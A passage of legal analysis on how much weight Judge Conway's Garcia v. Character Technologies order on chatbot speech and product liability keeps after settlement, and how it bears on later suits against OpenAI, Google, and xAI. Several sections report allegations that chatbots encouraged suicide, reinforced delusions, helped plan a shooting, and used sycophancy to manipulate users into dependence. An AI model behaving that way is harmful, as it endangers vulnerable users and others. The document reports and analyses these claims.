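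*Kohls* gives some support to this approach. Mendez objected to AB 2839 partly because almost anyone could sue under it before a deepfake had hurt anybody. He contrasted it with defamation and other torts that limit lawsuits to people who have suffered harm, and he named defamation, privacy and copyright claims as better ways to deal with deceptive media. Garcia sued over her own son's death, under general laws that critics of AB 2839 would have preferred to that statute.

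Conway would therefore probably have kept most of the lawsuit alive even if she had accepted the company's main argument. Garcia would have entered discovery with a harder case to prove about the messages on suicide, and the company would have been entitled to ask that a jury not award damages merely because it found the conversations disturbing. But a state that wanted to stop chatbots from criticising its governor could not have used the order to justify doing so.

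## Working out how much legal weight the order keeps after the settlement

Another judge might reason as the critics do, but whether that judge is free to do so depends on the order's legal weight. To work that out, a lawyer would check whether a higher court reviewed the order after May 2025, how the case ended, and whether any court vacated the order. The lawyer would then ask whom the order binds and how much it might persuade everyone else.

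### The request for an immediate appeal

A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court usually has to wait until the case is over to appeal. The main exception is an interlocutory appeal under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b), for which the trial judge must certify in writing that the order meets three conditions:

1. It involves a controlling question of law, meaning one that could change how the case comes out.
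2. There is substantial ground for difference of opinion about the answer.
3. An immediate appeal may materially speed up the end of the lawsuit.

The losing side then has ten days to ask the appeals court to hear the appeal, which it can still refuse to do. In an unrelated case, the US District Court for the District of Arizona quoted the Supreme Court's view that only "exceptional circumstances" justify these appeals. In *McFarlin v. Conseco Services* (2004), the Eleventh Circuit said they are for pure questions of law that it can answer without examining the facts closely.

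Character Technologies asked Conway for permission to appeal in June 2025. It said that users' right to receive information from generative AI was a "novel legal issue" and that her ruling could affect what millions of Americans can read, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). Google filed its own motion on aiding and abetting and asked her to pause the case during any appeal.

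The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress wrote one brief for Google's motion and another for Character Technologies'. In the Google brief, they argued that *Taamneh* requires a company to take part in the wrong "consciously and culpably", and that selling a general service does not show this. In the Character Technologies brief, according to NetChoice's summary, they stressed that no national precedent settles the constitutional status of AI-generated content and said this uncertainty could deter investment. In the same summary, NetChoice wrongly says Conway ruled that AI output is unprotected.

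In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), FIRE argued that the order met all three conditions. It called the status of LLM output a question of "pure, abstract law". To show disagreement, it cited appeals courts that protect the making of expression as well as the finished work, including the Ninth Circuit, which struck down a city's ban on tattoo parlours in *Anderson v. City of Hermosa Beach* (2010). It also cited two less protective decisions from the appeals court in Washington, D.C., which if anything helped show that disagreement. On the third condition, FIRE said a ruling for the company might end the case and even a ruling for Garcia would narrow it.

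### Would the order set a default, as *Zeran* did?

FIRE also argued that early rulings on a new technology can shape the law for decades, citing *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). An unknown person had posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's home phone number for orders. Zeran received many angry calls and death threats, and he sued AOL for being slow to remove the posts. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 barred his suit, reading the law broadly enough to protect a company even after someone tells it that a post is false.

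FIRE wrote that this reading "was not a foregone conclusion", yet hundreds of courts adopted it. The Supreme Court could have reconsidered it in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided that case on other grounds. In a blog post about its brief, FIRE said that the *Zeran* court got the law right, but that free expression would be "in serious trouble" if Conway's order became similarly influential. CDT and EFF made the same general point about early decisions, according to MLex's *CDT, EFF support US appellate review of alleged online harms to minors* (2025).

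Courts outside the Fourth Circuit followed *Zeran* although they didn't have to, which is good evidence that judges will adopt an early decision that doesn't bind them. It is a weaker guide to what will happen to Conway's order. *Zeran* came from an appeals court and held that a company is not liable for publishing, keeping or removing what its users post, a rule other judges could apply immediately, while Conway's speech ruling contains no such rule.

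Other judges could still follow Judge Conway and decline to decide "at this stage" whether chatbot output is speech. If they all did, and each case then settled, families would keep getting past motions to dismiss without any court ever answering the question. That would be a kind of default, and FIRE had reason to worry about it.

### Why Conway refused

Garcia opposed the appeal. Her lawyers conceded that the questions might be "controversial, important, or potentially influential for courts", but said answering them would do little to advance her negligence and wrongful death claims, as Mealey's reported in *Family* (2025).

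In a short docket entry, the court denied all four requests to file friend-of-the-court briefs, calling them unhelpful to its decision about an appeal (Mealey's, *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification*, 2025). A lawyer who cites the briefs of FIRE, CDT and EFF, or the trade groups should call them proposed briefs. They contain some of the best arguments against the order, but Conway never ruled on those arguments.

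In July, Conway refused both companies permission to appeal. MLex reported that she did so because the case would go on even if the Eleventh Circuit reversed her, and because that court could not review her ruling without analysing Garcia's factual allegations.

The first reason is strong because Garcia could still have pursued the company over missing age checks, and probably over much else, even if the appeals court had held that chatbot output is speech. FIRE's point that either answer would narrow the case applies to most legal questions, so it can't be enough on its own.

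The second reason is clearly right for Google, whose appeal depended on what its cloud services had involved. It holds for the speech question only if speech needs a human speaker. If speech doesn't need one, an appeals court could have answered the question from the messages quoted in the complaint.

In 2025, another federal judge did allow an immediate appeal on new questions about AI, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. A legal publisher had accused a startup of copying its case summaries to build an AI research tool. The judge remained "confident" in his ruling for the publisher, but he accepted that others could reasonably disagree and that the answers could change the trial (JD Supra, *Court Grants Interlocutory Appeal on AI Fair Use Issue*). He had already answered the questions himself at summary judgment, after both sides had gathered evidence. Conway had left the main question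 open, so she had less to send to an appeals court.

The judge's refusal to allow an immediate appeal meant only that no higher court reviewed the order. It doesn't make the order more authoritative. The company could still have appealed the order after a final judgment against it, but the settlement removed that chance.

### The settlement and the dismissal

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had settled. The newspaper Dawn reported that the Florida filing described a "mediated settlement in principle" of all claims between them. Conway dismissed the case late the same day, according to The Washington Post's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026). Mealey's report of the dismissal, *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026), is dated 9 January.

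Conway gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or, with good cause, reopen the lawsuit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Judges in Conway's court, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, often end settled cases this way. The court's *Order* in *Thompson v. AmeriLife Direct*, for example, dismissed the case "without prejudice", so the plaintiff could still return to court, and gave the parties 60 days to act. After that, the dismissal would be "with prejudice", ending the claims permanently. Conway's dismissal probably worked the same way, with a longer window.

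Ninety days from 7 January ended on 7 April. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2026) of 11 June in Garcia's case records that the court granted the parties' request for more time on 10 April, but it doesn't give the new deadline. A lawyer who needs the exact date the dismissal became final would need to check docket entry 271, which granted the extension, and whether anyone later filed a final order or a motion to reopen.

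The June order concerned a fee dispute. An Orlando firm, Newsome Law, had claimed a share of the settlement fees, saying that one of Garcia's lawyers was its employee when the lawyer joined the case. The firm's own records contradicted this, and the court struck the claim. Law360 was still calling the settlement "pending" when it covered the dispute in February. The dispute doesn't affect the speech ruling, but it explains why the docket shows months of activity after the case had supposedly ended in January.

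Duffy reported at the time that the terms of the settlement were not public. There was no trial, summary judgment ruling or finding of liability. Eric Goldman told The Washington Post that settling could prevent clear rulings on when AI companies are liable for their models' output. Calvert (2026) made a similar point in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* about the First Amendment and whether chatbots are products or services.

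After the settlement, Character Technologies announced on 12 October 2026 that it had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a US company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would wind down the app if no suitable buyer came forward. It filed in Delaware with more than $50 million in debt (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

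The bankruptcy doesn't change the order, but it makes a court less likely to answer the speech question in a suit against the same company, because a bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company that files. The pause doesn't normally cover other defendants, such as Google.

### Did a court cancel the order?

A court can vacate, or formally cancel, an order even if nobody appealed it. Companies that settle sometimes want this, especially if they expect similar suits in which the unfavourable decision could be cited against them.

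The leading case is *U.S. Bancorp Mortgage Co. v. Bonner Mall Partnership* (1994). A bank held the mortgage on an Idaho shopping mall whose owner had filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy. The owner won in the appeals court, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the bank's appeal. The two sides then settled, and the bank asked the Supreme Court to cancel the appeals court's decision.

The Court unanimously refused. When a case ends by chance or through the winner's own actions, courts often cancel the decision below, because the loser had no fair opportunity to challenge it. But the bank had given up that opportunity by settling. Justice Scalia, quoting an earlier dissent, wrote that precedents are "not merely the property of private litigants". Courts may cancel a decision after a settlement only in exceptional circumstances, and a settlement clause that provides for cancellation doesn't count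 as one. Otherwise a rich defendant who lost could pay the plaintiff to settle and have the precedent cancelled as part of the deal.

*Bonner Mall* was about an appeals court's decision, and a trial judge has more freedom to undo her own. She can withdraw an interim order any time before final judgment, and afterward she can grant relief under Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Courts disagree about how strictly *Bonner Mall* limits her in doing so. The Eleventh Circuit found exceptional circumstances in *Hartford Casualty v. Crum & Forster* (2016), where it set aside a trial court's decision so that a settlement between insurers could go ahead.

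The parties in *Garcia* could therefore have asked Conway to vacate the order, with some chance of success, but there is no sign in the record that they did. The court's June 2026 order recounts the notice of settlement, the dismissal and the extension, but doesn't mention a vacatur. Law360's case history, which runs to February 2026, lists no request for one.

The April extension gave the parties more time to propose a final order or judgment that both sides accepted, and that proposal might include a request to vacate the order at 785 F. Supp. 3d 1157. Unless a later docket entry contains such a request, the order still stands, so the docket is worth checking before citing the order.

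### Whom the order binds

The order does not bind judges in other cases. Federal district judges must follow the Supreme Court and the appeals court above them, but not each other. In *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), the Supreme Court noted that a district judge's decision is not binding precedent in other districts, in the same district, or "even upon the same judge in a different case". If another family sued a chatbot company in Orlando and Conway got the case, she could rule the other way.

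This surprises people partly because the order is published. In the federal appeals courts, only published opinions bind later panels of the same court. Conway's order appears in the *Federal Supplement*, a commercial series of selected trial court decisions. Inclusion there makes an order easier to find and cite but gives it no extra legal weight.

The order was provisional even within its own case. Under Rule 54(b), a judge may revise any ruling that resolves only part of a case until she enters judgment on all claims and parties. Conway could have reconsidered the speech question because of new evidence, a better argument or a change of mind. By the time the lawsuit settled, Garcia had replaced the complaint that the order addressed.

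Another family might also try to use the order through issue preclusion, a rule that stops a party from arguing an issue again after losing on it. For example, the family might sue Google over the same app and argue that Google can no longer deny having given the startup substantial help. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed some new plaintiffs to use a defendant's earlier loss in this way.

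The argument would fail for several reasons:

- Conway decided only that Garcia's allegations were enough to continue. She never found that Google had helped, and she left open whether the output was speech, so on both points there is no answer for a later court to reuse.
- Issue preclusion normally needs a final judgment. Some courts accept an interim ruling if it was firm enough, but a ruling that a judge limits to "this stage" is about as far from firm as a ruling can be.
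- Settlements don't usually count. In *Arizona v. California* (2000), part of a long dispute over water from the Colorado River, the Supreme Court said that a settlement ordinarily leads to no issue preclusion unless the parties clearly intended it to.
- Florida law would probably block a new plaintiff anyway. Garcia's claims arose under state law, and for such cases *Semtek v. Lockheed Martin* (2001) generally tells federal courts to apply the preclusion rules of the state where the first court sat. Florida still requires both sides to be the same as in the first case, or closely connected to them. Its Supreme Court kept that requirement in *Stogniew v. McQueen* (1995), when a patient suing her therapist wanted to rely on findings from a disciplinary case against him.

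A new family can't use Conway's rulings to stop the defendants from making their arguments again, and the defendants can't use the dismissal of the emotional distress claim, or the settlement, to stop a new family from suing. The settlement binds only the people who agreed to it. On the plaintiffs' side, those were Garcia and Sewell's father, who had become a plaintiff by the end of the case. They agreed for themselves and for their son's estate.

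### What could still persuade another judge

A judge who is free to ignore the order may still follow it if they think it is right. Judges deciding a new question like to know how others have handled it, and in 2025 they had very little else to consult. FIRE told the court that the order might be the first to directly address whether AI output is speech, and that many people were watching it as a sign of what was to come.

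Conway's order is worth reading because it came first, but that is not much of a reason to agree with it. She had no earlier chatbot rulings to test her reasoning against, and no appeals court reviewed it afterwards. There was also another ruling to compare it with almost from the start. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts her order with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive speech. As more courts rule, it matters less that Conway ruled first.

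Her free-speech discussion is also short, at about eight pages, and doesn't give other judges a full theory of machine-written speech. FIRE calls the analysis "cursory", which is harsh but has some basis, since she said little about why she chose the test she used.

The order also carries less weight because it leaves some arguments unaddressed. Character Technologies chose not to claim speech rights of its own, and the court declined to accept outside briefs arguing that it had them. The Supreme Court said in *Webster v. Fall* (1925) that questions which "merely lurk in the record" don't become precedent. A company in a later case could truthfully argue that Conway never considered whether training a model is a form of expression.

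Some parts of the order should carry more weight than others. The court's statement in a footnote that a chatbot has no rights should carry little, because no one had argued that it did.

The ruling that the company could assert its users' rights is more definite, and AI companies have more reason to cite it than any other part of the free-speech discussion. A plaintiff could answer that Conway didn't need to decide the point, since the company's defence failed on this motion anyway. Lawyers call such an unnecessary statement dictum, and judges feel freer to disregard it.

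The court's refusal to call the output speech is good authority for the modest proposition that a judge may decline to decide the question on a motion to dismiss if the defence has not explained why the output is speech. A fair citation would describe the order as "declining to hold, on a motion to dismiss, that chatbot output is speech".

The product ruling is probably the most useful part of the order to plaintiffs, because Conway decided the point, gave a limit that other judges can apply, and listed the defects that fell within it. But the ruling concerns Florida law, and a federal judge can only predict what the Florida Supreme Court would say about that. If a Florida appeals court ruled that apps are services rather than products, federal trial judges would normally have to follow that ruling instead of Conway's.

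The order's practical influence has been larger than its legal weight. Eric Goldman predicted on his blog that the ruling would lead plaintiffs' lawyers to bring more cases, but warned that an early win like this one might give them false hope. A company deciding whether to settle has to consider the cost of discovery and the risk that a judge will reason as Conway did, even though no judge is required to.

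The lawsuit has also influenced legislation. California state senator Steve Padilla worked with Garcia on a bill, signed in October 2025, that lets families sue chatbot operators who fail to make their products safe. According to The Washington Post, he credited her "fierce advocacy" for it. That influence came from a mother's testimony and a widely reported case, and legislators would have been just as free to act if Conway had dismissed the suit. Although they can rewrite their state's product liability law, courts decide what the First Amendment covers, so a statute that relied on the order to regulate what chatbots say would have to survive its own court challenge.

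The table shows what the two main rulings are worth in different places, as long as no later docket entry has cancelled the order.

| Where someone cites the order | The speech ruling | The product ruling | What counts for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same court, including Conway | Persuasive on waiting for evidence; no answer on whether output is speech | Persuasive, and likelier to be followed here than anywhere else | Eleventh Circuit and Supreme Court decisions; Florida appellate decisions on product law |
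| Another federal trial court in Florida | The same, though the judge has no earlier view of her own to defend | Persuasive, because the same state law applies | The same decisions |
| The Eleventh Circuit | Slight; it decides legal questions afresh, without deferring to trial judges | Slight, for the same reason | Its own precedents, Supreme Court decisions and Florida's highest court on state law |
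| A state court | Slight to moderate, depending on how little else the judge has to read | Moderate in Florida; weaker in states with different product law | That state's appellate courts; the US Supreme Court on the First Amendment |
| A legislature | No legal force, and no permission to regulate what chatbots say | No legal force; legislators can adopt or reject the same rule by statute | The Constitution, as courts apply it to the new law |

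## Applying the order to later chatbot cases

Searches of court reporting and legal commentary up to early December 2026 found no decision that cites the order's reasoning on speech. One may exist, because many trial court rulings get no press coverage. A lawyer can check by looking up 785 F. Supp. 3d 1157 in a citator, a database that lists later decisions citing a given case.

In July 2026 the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli wrote in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?*, published by Columbia Journalism Review, that courts had given no "definitive guidance" on the question. For now, lawyers have to work out how the order applies to a new case. That depends largely on whose First Amendment rights the company relies on and what a ruling against it would penalise.

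### A similar ruling on social media feeds

The decision most like Conway's concerns recommendation algorithms. California's SB 976 stops websites from showing children personalised feeds without a parent's consent and, by default, limits children's use of those feeds to an hour a day. Meta, YouTube and TikTok each challenged the law, in suits such as *TikTok v. Bonta* (Tech Justice Law Project, *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, 2025). In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila, of the federal trial court in San Jose, refused to block the law while their cases continue. He wrote that the companies had "failed to show at this stage of litigation" that their feeds are expressive, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026).

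Like Conway, Davila expected the company to show that the First Amendment applied. The Supreme Court put that burden on the person claiming protection in *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984), a case about demonstrators who wanted to sleep in tents near the White House.

Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article and thinks the ruling is badly wrong, says Davila "announced" that recommendation feeds are not expressive. He overlooks the words "at this stage", as do some accounts of Conway's order. But Davila also wrote that relying on an algorithm's "number-crunching capabilities is not an expressive judgment", which is firmer than anything Conway said about Character.AI.

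A family suing a chatbot company could cite both rulings. Davila's ruling would help most against a company that claims its own choices are expressive, as the platforms did, and less against one that relies on its users' right to receive output. It does not address text that an LLM writes, because the platforms' feeds mostly arrange posts that people made.

### Injury to someone other than the user

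In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim is suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack and helped him plan it. A survivor filed another federal suit in August 2026 against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, as Sutton reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (2026). No court is known to have made findings on the allegations in either suit.

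OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the widow's suit in September 2026. It made the ordinary tort arguments that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Free speech is evidently in dispute too, since the widow argued in her October reply that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

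It is harder to tell whose rights OpenAI relies on. Columbia Journalism Review says the company claims speech rights for a "nonhuman speaker", but it says the same about Character Technologies, even though that company had relied on its users' rights.

If OpenAI also asserts its users' First Amendment rights, Conway's ruling on third-party standing would support it. But the user in this case was the gunman. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice* (1949), the Supreme Court refused to protect speech that is an integral part of a crime, and people have little constitutional interest in receiving help with a murder. OpenAI would have a stronger argument if it focused on its other users. Most people who ask how a particular rifle works are hunters, novelists or just curious, and a large verdict might lead the company to stop answering them.

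The widow can cite *Rice v. Paladin*, the case about a manual for contract killers. But the manual's publisher had conceded its intent, while OpenAI denies even knowing about the plan.

Conway's ruling on negligence may be more useful to the widow than her ruling on speech. Under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a defendant in Florida generally owes a duty of care if its conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk. The court treated this as a low threshold and left it mostly to the jury to decide whether the particular injury was foreseeable. Conway found that releasing Character.AI created such a risk, and the widow could argue the same about releasing ChatGPT.

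OpenAI has a good counterargument, because the harm in *Garcia* was to the user, while here another person committed a crime. Florida courts have been reluctant to require people to warn about someone else's violence. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court held that a psychiatrist had no duty to warn a man his patient later killed. A chatbot company has less training in judging danger than a psychiatrist and far more people to watch.

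OpenAI can also cite *James v. Meow Media* on foreseeability. But the game makers in that case never communicated with the boy who carried out the shooting, whereas OpenAI's system received the gunman's messages. Discovery could show how much those messages revealed, and whether anyone at OpenAI noticed them or any filter flagged them. Those facts would matter whether or not ChatGPT's replies are speech.

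A claim that OpenAI should have alerted somebody would also be fairly easy to separate from the content of those replies, because a company can call the police without changing anything its chatbot says. The claim that ChatGPT should have refused to answer, or answered differently, is about what the chatbot said.

#### Other suits over harm to third parties

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. In a California state suit, lawyers for her estate allege that ChatGPT convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Soelberg's estate is among the plaintiffs in a separate federal suit, which OpenAI tried and failed to stop.

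The two suits therefore use the same messages to support different kinds of claim. His estate alleges, as Garcia did, that a chatbot harmed the person talking to it. His mother's estate faces the difficulty that she never used ChatGPT. A ruling that the messages are speech would affect both suits, but the arguments about duty would differ.

In a third case, a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026, saying that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

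That order raises the right to receive speech unusually directly. A company can close an account without involving the First Amendment, but a court order to keep it closed is government action against a particular reader. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. The ex-boyfriend could cite that case and Conway's recognition of users' rights, but he would still have to show that ChatGPT's output is speech. Even then, a judge could more easily justify blocking one person over a specific danger than North Carolina could its ban on a whole class of people.

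### Injury to the user

*Raine v. OpenAI* is closer to *Garcia*. The parents of a 16-year-old boy sued in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. According to Stanger and Schneier, OpenAI pleaded in its November 2025 answer that the parents' claims would restrain protected speech.

In an answer, unlike the motion to dismiss in *Garcia*, the defendant responds to the complaint's allegations and lists its defences, mainly to keep the right to use them later. It can state a defence in a sentence, without explaining whose speech is at stake, and the judge doesn't have to rule on it. OpenAI has therefore preserved its First Amendment defence, but it has not yet had to explain why the output is speech, which Conway said Character Technologies failed to do.

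OpenAI's answer also says that it offers ChatGPT "as is", with no promise of accuracy, and that the boy had got around its guardrails. The legal arguments are compatible, although Stanger and Schneier object to this combination. A defendant may plead alternative defences, and a publisher can decline to guarantee a cookbook's recipes and still insist that the book is speech.

In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and worsened users' mental health. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* and the suit on behalf of Suzanne Adams's estate among the cases.

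California uses this procedure when lawsuits in its courts share important questions of fact or law. One judge manages them all, but each plaintiff still has to prove their own case. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation, and its co-counsel filed four more suits on 14 October 2026 and expect them to join the existing group, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

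A ruling on speech in JCCP 5431 could therefore affect more families at once than Conway's did, but no such ruling was found. When the judge reaches the question, the precedents against Conway's order will carry more weight than they did in Orlando. *Olivia N. v. NBC* and *McCollum v. CBS*, which relied on the absence of incitement to rule for NBC and Ozzy Osbourne, were only persuasive authority for Conway. California trial judges have to follow the state's appeals courts, so a San Francisco trial judge has to follow these rulings or explain why they don't apply.

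The plaintiffs can explain that ChatGPT wrote each reply for a particular person who, the families allege, had described a delusion or a wish to die. They can also cite *Weirum*, the California Supreme Court's decision on the radio contest. Conway's order would help them argue that a judge should wait for evidence before extending the older cases to LLMs, but it can't override those cases.

The families may also have trouble using the product ruling in Garcia because it applied Florida law. The California judge who ruled in 2023 that social media platforms are not products still let a negligence claim go ahead. The judge in JCCP 5431 doesn't have to do the same, but the 2023 ruling shows how the families could lose on the product question and still keep most of their lawsuit.

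#### The suit over Google's Gemini

Another suit raises the speech question more directly. In June 2026, plaintiffs who blame Google's chatbot Gemini for a user's suicide opposed Google's request to dismiss their case. They told a federal judge that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). They added that Google's design choices did not turn "computer-generated outputs into expressive conduct". No ruling on Google's request was found.

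Their first argument goes further than the order. They could accurately cite Conway for the narrower point that a company seeking dismissal on free-speech grounds must explain why its chatbot's output is speech. Google's lawyers have had time to read her order and her critics' responses, so they have less excuse for relying on a loose comparison with video games.

The second argument is for cases in which the company claims developers' rights. Conway never had to decide that claim, so the plaintiffs would find more support in Barrett's *Moody* concurrence or Davila's ruling on feeds.

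### A state as the plaintiff

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. The case went to federal court, but in September a judge in Fort Pierce sent it back to state court, as Dickerson reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026). On 14 October eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, sued OpenAI in their own courts. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks Florida's suit offers other plaintiffs a "playbook" and shows lawmakers which chatbot features they might restrict.

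In these cases a state is seeking the penalties, so the First Amendment is relevant even without *New York Times v. Sullivan*. The risk of censorship is also greater than when a bereaved parent sues over one death, because an attorney general can choose which company to sue and may dislike what its chatbot says about politics.

Much of what the states allege, however, has little to do with whether the output is speech. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge in the eight new suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, including by giving its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+. People at the company made those claims to sell a product, which makes them commercial speech, and under *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980) the First Amendment does not protect commercial speech that is misleading. If the states prove the claims misleading, they can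 win on this point even if everything ChatGPT writes is fully protected.

The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, a claim the order would do little to support or defeat. The claim is mostly about what the company did with information, although OpenAI could cite *Sorrell*, the case about doctors' prescription records, to argue that rules on data can burden speech.

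The order is more relevant to the complaints about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The states say OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent. Conway counted human mannerisms among the alleged design defects of Character.AI, and a state could cite that part of her order. But requiring ChatGPT to be less agreeable would change what it says, and a state that decides how much a chatbot should agree with people is regulating something very close to opinion.

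#### Florida's request to halt new models

In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). No ruling on the request was found.

OpenAI could call an injunction on development a prior restraint, a government order that stops expression before it happens. Courts are more suspicious of these than of penalties afterwards. The injunction would stop engineers from building a system rather than stop anyone from publishing, but the First Amendment can also protect the means of producing speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used.

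Florida could respond by citing *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986). New York had moved to close an adult bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution, and the Supreme Court found no First Amendment problem because the illegal conduct had nothing to do with selling books. The comparison works best if Florida is worried about conduct, such as a model breaking into other people's computers, but it works badly if the danger lies in the model's answers to users, since the state would then be stopping a machine that produces speech because of that speech.

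Conway's order doesn't settle whether a court can stop all new models, and a Florida judge who used it to justify doing so would be extending it far beyond what it decided. The order concerns a private claim for damages over past harm, and it leaves open whether building a model is expression. Garcia also asked for drastic remedies, including the deletion of models, but the case ended before Conway had to rule on them.

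### A company challenging a law

xAI, the company behind Grok, has gone to court to protect its own rights. It sued in Denver on 9 April 2026 over SB 24-205, a Colorado law on "high-risk" AI systems, and the US Justice Department joined the challenge, according to the news digest *law and technology*. The law requires developers and users of such systems to prevent discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and health care. Among other things, they have to assess their systems for bias.

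xAI argues that the law would force it to change Grok's answers on racial justice. Its claim that building Grok is expressive is the argument about developers' rights that Character Technologies left out, so Conway's order neither accepts nor rejects it. Colorado could still borrow Conway's method and ask xAI to explain which choices by which people a particular output expresses.

xAI's best precedent is probably *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023). The Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples, because that would compel her to express a message she rejected. But Colorado had agreed in that case that the websites would be expressive. It has no reason to make the same concession about Grok, and without it xAI would have to show that the output is its own expression.

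Whether the First Amendment protects Grok's output depends partly on how Grok is used. The threat to free speech would be obvious if Colorado tried to dictate its answer to a question about affirmative action, but a landlord's use of a model that gave black applicants lower tenant scores would look more like ordinary discrimination. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a law about speech. A rejection score has a weaker claim to protection than the sign because nobody writes it to persuade anyone.

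On 27 April a federal magistrate judge temporarily stopped Colorado from enforcing the law, as *law and technology* also reported. Such an order keeps things as they are while a case continues and does not establish that Grok's output is speech. No later ruling in the case was found.

#### Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools

In July 2026 xAI also sued to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that produce fake nude images of people. In a post from *strict scrutiny*, Masnick and Gellis's collection of posts on the website Techdirt, Masnick calls the tools "bad" and the lawsuit a good one. He argues that Minnesota could have banned AI-made sexual images of children but wrote a much broader law.

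He draws a comparison with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images without consent. In 2020 the state's highest court refused to create a new category of unprotected speech for such images. It upheld the law anyway, because the state had a compelling interest and had drafted the law narrowly. The law applied only to people who shared images intentionally and without consent, and who knew or should have known that the person shown expected privacy. It also had seven exemptions, including one for images of public interest.

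That dispute was about protection, and the new one should be too. Minnesota could cite Conway and deny that an AI-made image is speech, but the argument would be weaker than in *Garcia*. A person who asks for a fake nude of a named classmate has decided what the picture should show, so a human speaker is easier to identify than in Sewell's conversations with Daenerys. The California deepfake case, *Kohls*, is a better guide because the people there also used AI to make something they had in mind. Minnesota would do better to concede that the images are speech and defend its law as protecting privacy.

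xAI still has to separate its own rights from its users'. The user may be expressing something repulsive, while the company sells the tool that draws it. xAI could cite Conway's ruling on third-party standing when it argues on its users' behalf. No decision in the Minnesota suit was found.

### Defamation

In a libel suit, each side's interests differ from those in Garcia. The plaintiff needs the chatbot's output to count as a statement that someone can be liable for, while the company benefits from the First Amendment rules that make libel hard to prove.

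Radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in a Georgia state court in June 2023 (*Walters v. OpenAI*), alleging that ChatGPT had told a user researching a lawsuit that Walters was embezzling from a gun-rights group. Judge Tracie Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 (Brown and Hummel, *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*, 2024), then ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, the same week as Conway's order. OpenAI's law firm, Gibson Dunn (2025), called the case the first of its kind against an AI developer.

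Cason decided the case at summary judgment, with evidence that Conway didn't have. The user, a journalist, had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and soon worked out that the story was false, so Cason found that he could not reasonably have taken it as fact. She also found no proof that OpenAI had been careless or had acted with "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the risk that it is. Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual damages.

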